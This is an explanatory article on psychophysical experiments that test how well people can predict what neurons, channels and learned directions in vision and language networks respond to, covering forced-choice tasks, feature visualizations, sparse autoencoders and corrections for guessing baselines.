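# Psychophysical tests of how well people understand learned features

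## What it means to test a person's understanding of a feature

Psychophysical tests of learned features measure how well people can tell what a given part of a neural network responds to. In a typical experiment, a participant studies pictures or snippets of text that strongly activate one part of the network, then makes a judgment about a new input. The researcher scores that judgment against what the network computed for the same input. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks work internally, often call a neuron or other component "interpretable". That claim is as much about people as about the network, and these experiments test it on people.

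### Units and their activations

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. In the simplest case, each number belongs to one neuron. The neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, commonly one that sets negative values to zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input.

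Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same weights at every position in the picture, so each channel produces a grid of activations. Researchers have to condense this grid to get one number per image. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, average over all positions, while other studies take the maximum. This choice can change whether a participant's prediction counts as correct. If a channel responds to stripes, a small striped cushion in the corner of a photograph can produce a high maximum but a low average, so a participant who predicts a strong activation would be right under the maximum and wrong under the average.

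A "unit" is any component that a study tests, whether a neuron, a channel or a direction in activation space. If a layer has N neurons, its activations for an input x form a vector f(x) with N entries. A neuron's activation is one of those entries, and the activation of a direction u is their weighted sum f(x)·u. A feature is the input pattern that a unit responds to, whether or not anyone can understand it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties that humans understand, but decided against it because a network may well learn a property that nobody understands yet. That definition would also make it pointless to test whether people can understand a feature.

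Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* describes one that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no evident quality in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that a single neuron in a language model may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Polysemantic neurons complicate any test of a person's understanding, because a participant whose reference examples all show cats learns something true about the neuron but will wrongly expect it not to respond to cars.

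The usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to several unrelated features is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated in small networks trained on synthetic data. An n-dimensional space can fit only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons if it can tolerate some interference between them. The interference stays small when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two rare features seldom occur together. One of the toy networks had two dimensions for five features. When the features were common, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Five directions in two dimensions cannot each have their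 own axis, and in a larger network the same crowding means that individual neurons help represent several unrelated features.

If features are directions, it makes sense to look for the directions and leave the neurons aside. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train for this purpose on the activations of the first. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write its first half as

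$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

where e is the list of activations from the original network, W and b stand for learned weights and offsets, and σ is a function that, in most designs, leaves the bulk of the entries at zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one SAE latent. The second half of the SAE rebuilds e from z, and training pushes the rebuilt version towards the original while keeping few latents active. Chiaburu and colleagues turned 384 activations for each patch of an image into 12,288 latents, of which their sparsest design used at most 100 at a time.

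Early comparisons favoured latents over neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In a manual inspection of 50 random neurons and 50 random latents, the neurons appeared significantly less interpretable. An automated comparison of 100 of each, in which a language model wrote explanations and predicted activations from them, also favoured the latents. However, SAEs are not trained to produce latents that people understand. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a set of latents can be numerous, sparse and nearly orthogonal without matching any concept a person would recognise, and they cite several recent studies that found latents fragile or unreliable. Whether people understand a given latent is therefore as much an open question as it was for neurons.

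### Rating, naming and prediction

The method for testing a person's understanding of a feature comes from psychophysics, which measures the relation between a stimulus and what an observer perceives. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe psychophysical experiments as using tightly controlled, simple stimuli and simple responses. A subject might sit in a dark room, look at grey lines or dots on a screen, and respond on seeing a particular one. Such simple tasks can be very informative. For example, behavioural work in the 1930s established that people locate a sound partly by the difference in when it reaches each ear, and this finding guided the later search for the mechanism in the brain. In a test of learned features, the stimulus is a set of reference examples together with a new input, the query, and the response is a click, a choice or a number. The researcher knows the unit's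 activation and the participant has to judge it, as with brightness or loudness in a classical experiment.

Interpretability researchers may ask participants how clear a feature seems (rating), what the feature is (naming), or which new inputs activate the unit (prediction). The answers can diverge, as in the following invented example. Suppose channel 212 of a vision network responds to bold parallel bands on any material, but not to thin lines. The nine images that activate it most happen to show deck chairs, awnings and rugby shirts, so it looks like a unit for striped fabric. Three participants study these images, rate the clarity of the feature from 1 to 5, name it, and predict whether each of four new images activates the unit.

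| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity rating | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Name | "striped fabric" | "not sure, something bold" | "stripes" |
| Striped deck chair (activates) | yes | yes | yes |
| Plain linen shirt (does not) | no | no | no |
| Zebra (activates) | no | yes | yes |
| Pinstripe suit (does not) | yes | no | yes |
| Correct predictions | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Ana is the most confident and gives a name that fits every reference image, but her predictions are no better than chance. Ben finds the feature obscure, yet he predicts every query correctly. All three participants would have scored perfectly if the deck chair and the linen shirt had been the only queries, so a prediction score depends on the choice of queries as well as on the participant.

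Ana's 5 records an impression, and there is no answer key to check it against. Leavitt and Morcos warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that a striking graphic can give people a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it is accurate. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues had participants describe features from six vision models and rate their confidence in the descriptions. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, whose features ranked last when participants had to click on the place where a feature appears in a new image. Lukewarm impressions are no more reliable. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations...* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues found that opinions of a set of computer-generated reference images varied greatly, yet participants who were shown those images picked the one of two photographs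 that activated the feature 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

A name carries more information than a rating, but it is hard to score. Channel 212 outputs only a number for each image, so there is no correct caption to compare with "striped fabric" or "stripes". Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the vision models they studied offer no reliable way to judge whether a description matches an internal feature. They therefore used a separate image-and-text model to score how well each description fitted the images that activate the feature, and accepted that this model has biases of its own. Another solution is to give the name to a second reader, often a language model, and measure how well that reader predicts the unit's activations, which is in effect an indirect prediction test. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object that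 the resulting score mixes up the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the latent.

A prediction doesn't need a judge to mark it once the researcher has decided which queries to use and how strong an activation must be to count. The network has computed an activation for the zebra, and the participant's "yes" or "no" either agrees with it or does not. The researcher must still separate real discrimination from a habit of saying yes.

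Chiaburu and colleagues asked the same people to name latents and to predict their activations, using two SAE latents from a model that processed photographs of birds. Participants saw five strongly activating images, each divided into 16 patches with the activation of every patch marked as low, medium or high, and wrote down what they thought the latent responded to. They then filled in the 16 scores for each of ten further images. Most participants correctly named "branches" for one latent and "water" for the other. They did less well at prediction, where the mean correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. A language model that worked from written captions of the patches reached 0.66 and 0.88, so the latents could be predicted better than the participants managed.

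The study is small, with two latents and 16 participants. It began with 21, but the researchers excluded those whose explanations were missing or very vague. This favours people who can name what a latent responds to, which makes the gap between their explanations and their predictions more informative. A person can evidently know that a latent has to do with branches without knowing how strongly a blurred twig behind a bird's tail will activate it.

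### Forward simulation and falsifiable claims

The prediction test goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that much of the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted the alternatives by how closely each resembles real use. One of their experiments with real people and simplified tasks is forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must work out what the model will output, "regardless of the true output". If a model mistakes a husky for a wolf, the correct answer is "wolf", because the test measures knowledge of the model. They also counted the intruder task, in which a person looks for the item that does not belong, as a form of forward simulation. Their list includes a "binary forced choice", in which people pick the better of two explanations. Despite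 its name, this is a rating of explanations, unlike the later forced-choice tasks in which participants pick the input that activates a unit.

Researchers went on to run forward simulation in many different ways, some of which undermined the test. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) lists three studies in which people had to predict the model's behaviour on the same examples they had seen with explanations, so a participant could pass from memory. Using one of the nine reference images as a query would be the equivalent mistake for channel 212.

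All of this work concerned a model's final decisions. Borowski and colleagues applied the task to activations inside the network and, to their knowledge, were the first to do so. In their version, the reference images serve as the explanation, and the activation of a single channel replaces the model's output.

Leavitt and Morcos argued for such tests because interpretability research, in their view, relied too heavily on intuition and produced too few claims that an experiment could refute. One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. Some popular methods produced convincing-looking maps that barely changed when researchers reset all of the model's weights to random values. In other researchers' tests, the maps helped people predict a model's behaviour only slightly or not at all.

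Claims like "Channel 212 is a stripe detector" have been criticised because they do not say what evidence would count against them. A falsifiable version would be that people who have studied the channel's nine reference images are better at picking which of two new images activates it than people who have seen no reference images. Borowski and colleagues made this comparison, and participants without references stayed close to chance. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same demand to SAEs, a newer method, and ask that claims about the inside of a model be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

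### What a correct prediction leaves open

Ben's perfect score on channel 212 shows that he can tell what activates it, but it doesn't show what the channel does for the network, which might classify deck chairs just as well without it. Researchers test what a unit does by ablation, which means switching it off and observing how the output changes. The evidence that Leavitt and Morcos review is mixed. In one language model, a neuron tracked the sentiment of a text, yet ablating it barely affected the model's ability to detect sentiment. In another study, ablating units selective for linguistic properties did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

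Paulo and Belrose argue that a test comparing an SAE latent's predicted and actual activations is correlational and may miss the latent's causal effect on the output. A claim about that effect needs an intervention on the network, however well people predict activations. Lee and colleagues report that intervening on a latent often changes several behaviours at once, or changes behaviour on one input but not on a similar one. They also describe a case in which strengthening related latents helped a model write code that used regular expressions.

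The other gap is between recognising a feature and describing it. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and so tell activating from non-activating examples, even if its meaning doesn't fit into a few words. People recognise faces and handwriting that they would struggle to describe, and the same may be true of a texture or a turn of phrase. A participant who predicts correctly without naming the pattern may still have words for it, since many prediction tasks never ask for any. But a study that collected only names would have ranked Ben last, and failing to name a feature is weak evidence of failing to understand it.

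## Forced-choice tasks that ask which input activates the feature

When Ana, Ben and Carla judged new images for channel 212, each had to decide how much evidence a "yes" required. A forced choice removes that decision. The participant sees two queries, knows that only one activates the unit strongly, and must choose which one. A habit of saying yes doesn't affect the score, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Psychophysicists call this design a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC). Since 2020, researchers have adapted Borowski and colleagues' version to newer networks and other kinds of unit.

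### One trial, step by step

Borowski and colleagues tested channels of Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They ran 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, through the network. For each channel, they ranked the photographs by the channel's average activation over all positions. They took the strongly activating images from the top of this ranking and the weakly activating ones from the bottom, where the averages were negative.

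In a trial for channel 212, for example, the participant might see nine strongly activating photographs of deck chairs, awnings and rugby shirts on one side of the screen, and nine weakly activating ones, perhaps of foggy hills and bowls of soup, on the other. Two new photographs, a zebra and a misty lake, appear in the middle. The participant chooses the one they think also activates the channel strongly by clicking 1, 2 or 3 beneath it, where 1 means "not confident" and 3 means "very confident". There is no time limit, but the computer records the response time. A green frame then marks the correct photograph, and the next trial concerns a different channel.

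Ana thought channel 212 detected striped fabric, so she rejected the zebra in the yes-or-no test. In a forced choice between the zebra and a misty lake, she would probably pick the zebra, because the lake looks even less like striped fabric. The participant only has to rank the two images, so a partly wrong idea of the feature is often enough to choose correctly.

Borowski and colleagues wanted to estimate the most that reference images could convey, so they made the task easy by taking the queries, like the references, from the extreme ends of the ranking. Participants sat in a darkened chamber with their chins on a rest, 60 cm from the screen. The experimenters told participants who knew nothing about neural networks that a "computer program" had "favorite images" and asked them to find another. Different participants saw different photographs for the same channel, so a single easy or misleading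 photograph could not determine the channel's score.

The first experiment compared three kinds of trial: nine reference photographs on each side, nine synthetic reference images on each side, and no references. To make a synthetic image, an algorithm starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation, or to lower it for the weakly activating side. The researchers used the popular version of this technique that Olah and colleagues published in 2017 as "feature visualization". The queries were always photographs.

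Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels under each condition. They were correct in 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference images, they scored close to chance. With photographs, they were also more often very confident, and they gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the photographs as a simple baseline.

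The comparison needs the trials without references because some photographs may look like the sort of thing a network would respond to, and a participant could exploit that without knowing anything about the channel. Participants performed near chance on those trials, so they could tell very little from the queries alone, and the references account for nearly all of the above-chance accuracy in the 92% and 82% results.

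### How much to show, and to whom

In a second experiment, which covered 80 channels, 23 participants saw either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without an equal number of weakly activating ones. When they saw only one strongly activating image, they were right 73% of the time if it was a photograph and 64% if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy rose to 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Adding strongly or weakly activating images tended to help, and helped more when the images were photographs.

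Channel 212 illustrates the case for nine images. One photograph of a deck chair on a beach could illustrate stripes, canvas, wood, sand or sunshine. Adding images of a rugby shirt and an awning eliminates most of these possibilities. Several images are also more likely to reveal that a unit is polysemantic. In pilot tests, participants preferred nine images to four. Articles about neural networks often illustrate a unit with a single synthetic image, which puts their readers in the same position as the participants who scored 64%.

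Weakly activating images provide contrast. If the strongly activating photographs all show striped objects outdoors, a weakly activating photograph of a plain tent on a lawn suggests that the outdoor setting is irrelevant. Three participants said these images had strongly influenced their decisions. But a few said that when one query clearly belonged with the weakly activating images, they chose the other. This works even for someone who has no idea what activates the unit, and Colin and colleagues later confirmed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can beat chance when the strongly activating references give them almost no information. Weakly activating references therefore suit a study of the best performance people can reach, but they are a problem in a study of whether people understand what the unit responds to.

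The second experiment also compared 10 people who knew about convolutional networks with 13 who did not, and found no significant difference. These groups are too small to rule out a modest advantage for experts. Still, the result encouraged later researchers to recruit members of the public online, where they could test far more people and units.

Another worry was that published examples make units look more interpretable than they usually are, because researchers pick the examples by hand. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were hand-picked for their interpretability. Participants did slightly better on these, but the difference was significant only when photographs and synthetic images were analyzed together (p = 0.035). With so few hand-picked channels, this result suggests only that selection may matter a little in this task. The task was also so easy that participants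 had little room to do worse on randomly chosen channels.

Some channels were still hard. The easy ones seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, such as dogs rather than people. The hard ones tended to have varied reference images, match no familiar concept, or respond to a tiny detail, such as an eye, that participants could overlook. Difficulty also depended on the type of reference image. For one channel, four of ten participants answered correctly when they saw synthetic images and nine of ten when they saw photographs, while another channel showed the reverse. The researchers said they were often surprised when participants found the right image and could not explain how the participants had done it.

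### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Photographs are limited as references because features seldom occur alone in them. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, so nine photographs of dogs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. A synthetic image should contain only what drives the activation. Advocates of synthetic images therefore argued that they show what causes a unit to respond, while photographs might show only what tends to accompany the cause. Borowski and colleagues' task could not settle this, because a participant who thinks an eye unit responds to faces will still choose a dog over a lake.

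Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict what happens when part of the image is covered. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of Inception V1 and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of the picture. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it kept the activation as high as possible. In a forced-choice task, participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more strongly. Because both copies came from the same photograph, knowing which kind of scene activated the channel did not help.

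Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference, always without weakly activating images:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the channel
- no references

The blurred photographs were meant to combine the familiarity of natural images with a strong hint about where to look. Fifty online participants in each group completed 18 trials, one per channel.

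Participants who saw synthetic images were right in 67–68% of trials, compared with 66–67% for those who saw any other kind of reference. Participants without references were still right in 60%. References significantly improved accuracy, but the kind of reference made no significant difference, so synthetic images had no detectable advantage over ordinary photographs. Carelessness is unlikely to explain these scores, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

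The 60% accuracy shows that people can often guess which patch matters without knowing anything about the channel. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how accurate simple rules would be. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained more visible gave 63%, as did choosing the copy whose patch covered the less varied part of the picture, such as a stretch of blue sky. For the object rule, three of the researchers marked the main object in each photograph, and the 63% is the average of their scores. A majority vote among the three would have scored about 70%, which is more than participants achieved with any references. That comparison favors the rule because it pools three people's judgments, but it indicates how much of the task a person can solve by looking at the queries alone.

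The intervention may partly explain the low scores. A square of fixed size cannot neatly cover an eye or a thin stripe, and in some photographs the two patches changed the activation by similar amounts. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies. It also varied much more between channels than between kinds of reference.

A later experiment limited the conclusion to the synthetic images of that period. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a new way to generate these images. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. Their method fixes the strengths at the average for natural photographs and adjusts only the positions, which keeps out much of the noisy fine detail that spoils synthetic images for newer networks. They tested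 the results on the occlusion task with 174 participants and three networks. People who saw the new images did significantly better than people without references, but people who saw the older kind did not.

That is good evidence that the new images work better than the old ones, but the experiment had no group with photographs, so it doesn't show whether synthetic images now work as well as photographs. It also used units from the output layer, each of which stands for a named class such as peacock or broccoli. A reference image that a participant can recognise as a peacock effectively labels the unit, and units in the middle of a network have no such label.

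In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the patches by the same rule as the 2021 study, and even participants without references were right 83% of the time. The patch that preserved the activation often lay on an empty background, which made the answer obvious. For the main experiment, they moved that patch onto another object or a different part of the same object. Participants without references had scored only 60% under the same rule with different units and photographs, so researchers have to measure the no-reference score again whenever the queries change.

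### Comparing networks

All of these results except Fel and colleagues' came from a single network. Larger networks seemed likely to be easier to understand, because a network with more units has less need for superposition, and networks trained on more data make decisions more similar to people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this expectation on nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. The set included convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together.

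The researchers used Borowski and colleagues' original task, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating references and queries from the extremes. They chose a layer at random and then a unit within it, because convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers and a plain random draw would have favoured those. Online participants gave more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. Each participant judged 40 different units.

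Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model when the references were photographs. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the most modern designs, scored slightly below GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The models' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it was not visibly related to how well people predicted what activated their units. How closely a model's decisions resembled human ones didn't matter either.

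Photographs also helped people more than synthetic images in all seven models tested with both. The researchers left two vision transformers out of this comparison because there was no generally accepted way to generate synthetic images for them. One of the seven models was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small changes to an image that mislead a network. Other researchers had argued that such training makes synthetic images clearer. The training raised the score with synthetic images well above that of an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more.

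By this point it was well established that, for queries at the extremes, people did better with photographs than with the 2017 kind of synthetic image. The absolute scores varied more. The two laboratory experiments had given 92% correct with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, then 91% and 72%. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues had repeated the original experiment online with 260 people and a subset of the channels, and obtained 84% and 65%. A figure such as "82% correct with synthetic images" therefore applies only to a particular set of channels and participants, but photographs scored higher in all three experiments.

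These experiments also differed in whether participants were told if their answers were right. Borowski and colleagues gave feedback after every trial, as did Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. In the occlusion study, participants received it only during practice. Feedback teaches people the task without the researcher hinting that they should attend to colours or shapes. Many of the lay participants in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment said it had helped them find new strategies. But feedback can teach people tricks that raise their scores as well as how to read the references. It can also teach them about a particular unit, which helps if that unit comes up again. This could have happened in the original laboratory experiment, where each participant saw the same 45 channels under all three conditions. The 2021 experiments avoided this by assigning each person to one kind of reference.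 None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so nobody knows how much it added to the scores.

The finding that scale brought no improvement needs qualification. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, the smallest they thought would matter in practice, so it could easily have missed a gain of two or three. The uniform 80% also applies only to the easiest queries, and it fell sharply with less extreme ones. A more serious problem is that the score people can reach without useful references differs between networks. Colin and colleagues measured it for two of the nine models and found that correcting for it reversed their order. Small differences in raw scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking networks.

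Newer evidence still supports the broad conclusion. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues used SAE latents and entirely different tasks, and again found no significant correlation between a model's performance and how well people understood its features. They tested only six models, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship. It seems that nobody has shown that better vision models have more understandable features, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that performance and understandability are unrelated.

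### Neurons and learned directions

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's comparison depended on a network's features corresponding to its individual units. Superposition gives reason to doubt this, so people who fail to understand the neurons might still understand the features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this possibility by running the forced-choice task on neurons and on directions learned from the same layers of two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16.

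They found the directions by non-negative matrix factorisation, an older relative of the sparse autoencoder. The activations of a layer form a table A, with one row for each image and one column for each neuron. The method looks for two smaller tables whose product comes as close as possible to A:

$$A \approx ZD^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0$$

Each column of D is a direction, and each row of Z gives how much of each direction one image contains. No entry can be negative, so the method builds an image's activations only by adding directions, which cannot cancel each other. Colin and colleagues preferred this method to an SAE because the activations they studied were never negative, and an SAE can learn directions that could not occur among them. They also considered the method more stable.

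To make the comparison fair, they paired each neuron with a direction. They took the 300 images that most strongly activated the neuron, learned ten directions from the layer's activations for those images, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. They then checked that the directions influenced the networks' outputs at least as much as the neurons did, because a direction could be easy to recognise but irrelevant to what the network does.

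Participants saw nine strongly activating photographs on the right, nine contrasting ones on the left and two query photographs between them. They had to pick the query that shared a visual pattern with the photographs on the right. Each person judged either 40 neurons or 40 directions. The researchers recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of 392.

| Experiment | Network | Contrasting images | Correct, neurons | Correct, directions |
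|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | least activating | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | weakly activating, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | weakly activating, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The task was changed after Experiment I to address a flaw. If a neuron responds to fish scales, its strongly activating images show fish and its least activating ones may all show dogs, so participants can match a query to the fish without noticing the scales. For Experiments II and III, the researchers searched the 400 least activating images for ones with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating images, or with labels from a slightly broader category. This made it harder to succeed just by telling kinds of object apart, such as vehicles and food. The score for neurons fell slightly and the score for directions did not, so the advantage of directions grew from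 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. After looking through the trials themselves, however, the researchers judged that the control had only partly worked.

The advantage of directions over neurons was statistically significant in all three experiments, but moderate. Participants scored about 26 to 29 points above chance on neurons and about 32 to 35 on directions. People evidently learn a good deal from the images that activate a single neuron, at least enough to pass an easy test. The advantage of directions was greater in deeper layers, where networks tend to represent objects and their parts. Accuracy for directions rose with depth in both networks (r = 0.35 and 0.38), while the correlations for neurons were weaker and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

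The choice between neurons and directions also affected the comparison of the two networks. Participants did about equally well on ResNet50's neurons and VGG16's, but they did significantly better on ResNet50's directions (85.1%) than on VGG16's (81.5%). This may be because ResNet50 spreads its features over more neurons. Colin and colleagues scored how closely each direction followed a single neuron, from 0 if it drew equally on all neurons to 1 if it coincided with one. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. They took this as a sign of greater superposition in ResNet50, though in the abstract for the journal version Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) call its representations only "potentially more superposed". A ranking based on neurons, including the one in the nine-model comparison, can therefore place a network lower because of how it arranges its features.

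The comparison may favour directions over neurons. Colin and colleagues sampled neurons at random but chose each direction from ten candidates as the one that was most often dominant, and a pattern that dominates many images may be easier to spot. They chose directions this way because a random direction might have captured only noise, and choosing by importance to the network's output would have favoured directions more obviously. They also learned each set of directions from images that already activated one neuron, whereas researchers usually train an SAE on a layer's activations for a whole dataset. The experiments are good evidence that people can understand learned directions better than neurons in these two networks, but only indirect evidence about SAE latents.

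## Why a high forced-choice score can overstate understanding

In the nine-model comparison, people picked the right query about 80% of the time, which is 30 points above chance, but some of those points come from sources other than understanding. Participants can rule out the wrong query without knowing what the unit responds to. The queries come from the far ends of the ranking, where a vague or partly wrong idea of the unit is often enough to choose correctly. Participants can also match pictures by their general resemblance without forming any idea of the unit.

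### Ruling out the wrong query

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) lists elimination as a strategy for solving the task, meaning that participants rule out the query that matches the weakly activating references. Colin and colleagues give an example from the nine-model comparison. In one trial, the weakly activating photographs make it obvious that the neuron does not detect corn, which is enough to answer correctly even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating photographs share.

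To measure how much elimination adds to the score, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking (around 25,000th of 50,000), which carry little or no information about what activates the unit. They kept the weakly activating references, so participants could still answer by elimination.

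Participants in the control would have scored 50% if the task measured only how well people understand what activates a unit. For ResNet-50, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). Both scores are significantly above chance. The extra 10 points for ResNet-50 are as large as the differences between models that the nine-model study set out to detect. The two baselines differ by 6.4 points, so a comparison that assumes a 50% baseline for every model favours some models over others. The control doesn't show why the baselines differ. Perhaps ResNet-50's weakly activating photographs look more alike, which would make a weakly activating query easier to rule out.

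This result is compatible with that of Borowski and colleagues, whose participants scored close to chance without references. Their control removed both sets of references, so it measures only how well people can answer from the queries alone. The mid-ranked photographs neutralise the strongly activating references but leave the weakly activating ones in place. Together, the two results suggest that the extra accuracy comes from the weakly activating references, and that a study whose only control is a condition without references will not detect this effect. The inference is indirect, because Borowski and colleagues tested ten people on a different network, and neither team ran both controls on the same units.

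The mid-ranked photographs may also give a biased estimate of how much people rely on elimination in an ordinary trial. Participants who expect a pattern but see nine unrelated pictures may give up on them and rely more on elimination, which would make the baseline too high. Or they may see a false pattern in the pictures and choose the wrong query because of it, which would make the baseline too low.

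A defender of the task could reply that knowing what a unit does not respond to is part of understanding it. Borowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which negative examples helped people grasp a set of data. In their own experiments, the weakly activating photographs had negative average activations, so they show what lowers a channel's activation. A participant who has learned that corn lowers it, for example, can correctly predict that new pictures of corn will too.

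Knowing what leaves a channel inactive is real but limited knowledge of the channel. A participant who has learned only that foggy hills and bowls of soup leave channel 212 inactive will choose a zebra over a misty lake, but can only guess between the zebra and a pinstripe suit. Whether elimination should count therefore depends on the claim being tested. The full score is relevant to the claim that people can tell what raises a channel's activation from what lowers it, but elimination inflates the score as evidence that people know the channel responds to bold stripes.

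### Correcting for the baseline

In the nine-model comparison, the scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The ranking reverses when Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is 26.4 points above (they give 27).

Subtraction ignores how much room each baseline leaves for improvement. From 60%, a score can rise by at most 40 points, while from 53.6% it can rise by 46.4. The usual correction for guessing in psychology allows for this. Suppose that people understand the unit in a share k of trials and always answer those correctly. In the remaining trials they rely on elimination and guesswork, which succeed with probability b. The expected score s is then

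$$s = k + (1-k)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

For ResNet-50, k is 0.23 / 0.40 = 0.575. For ViT-B/32, it is 0.264 / 0.464 = 0.569.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline with mid-ranked references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above the baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the room above the baseline | 0.575 | 0.569 |

Under the second correction the models are practically tied, and rounding the published scores to whole percentages could change which comes out ahead. The reversal therefore depends on the choice of correction. Division is right if people use elimination only when they can't answer from understanding, while subtraction is right if understanding adds the same number of points whatever the baseline. Nobody has tested which assumption is closer to how participants behave, though the one behind division seems more natural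 for a score that cannot exceed 100%.

Even the subtracted scores don't clearly separate the two models. Each published score comes from about 2,520 trials, with 63 participants judging 40 units each. If every trial were independent, the gap of 3.4 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 7.1 points. The true interval is probably wider, because answers from the same person or about the same unit tend to be alike.

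The control is good evidence that elimination inflates raw scores by different amounts for different models, but it only weakly supports the claim that ViT-B/32 has the more understandable units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had already concluded that none of the differences between their models, including the original 3-point difference, was large enough to matter in practice, and most were not statistically significant.

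### Queries from the extremes

Even after correcting for elimination, we can't know how well people would do with more ordinary queries. The nine-model study drew its photographs from ImageNet's training set, which contains about 1.28 million. For each unit, the researchers reserved the 180 most strongly activating photographs as references and took the strongly activating queries from the next 20, so every one of these queries was in the top 0.02% of the set. They chose the weakly activating queries in the same way from the opposite end.

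Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then repeated the experiment with the same references but less extreme queries. They used two models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images. The last column of the table follows from the size of the training set.

| Difficulty | Source of the strongly activating query | Photographs that activate the unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | places 181 to 200 | about 200 |
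| Medium | 99th percentile | about 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | about 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | about 192,000 |

Accuracy fell as the queries became less extreme. The researchers call even the first step, from easy to medium, a "drastic drop". With synthetic references, participants scored close to chance on medium queries, and the researchers did not test those references with harder queries.

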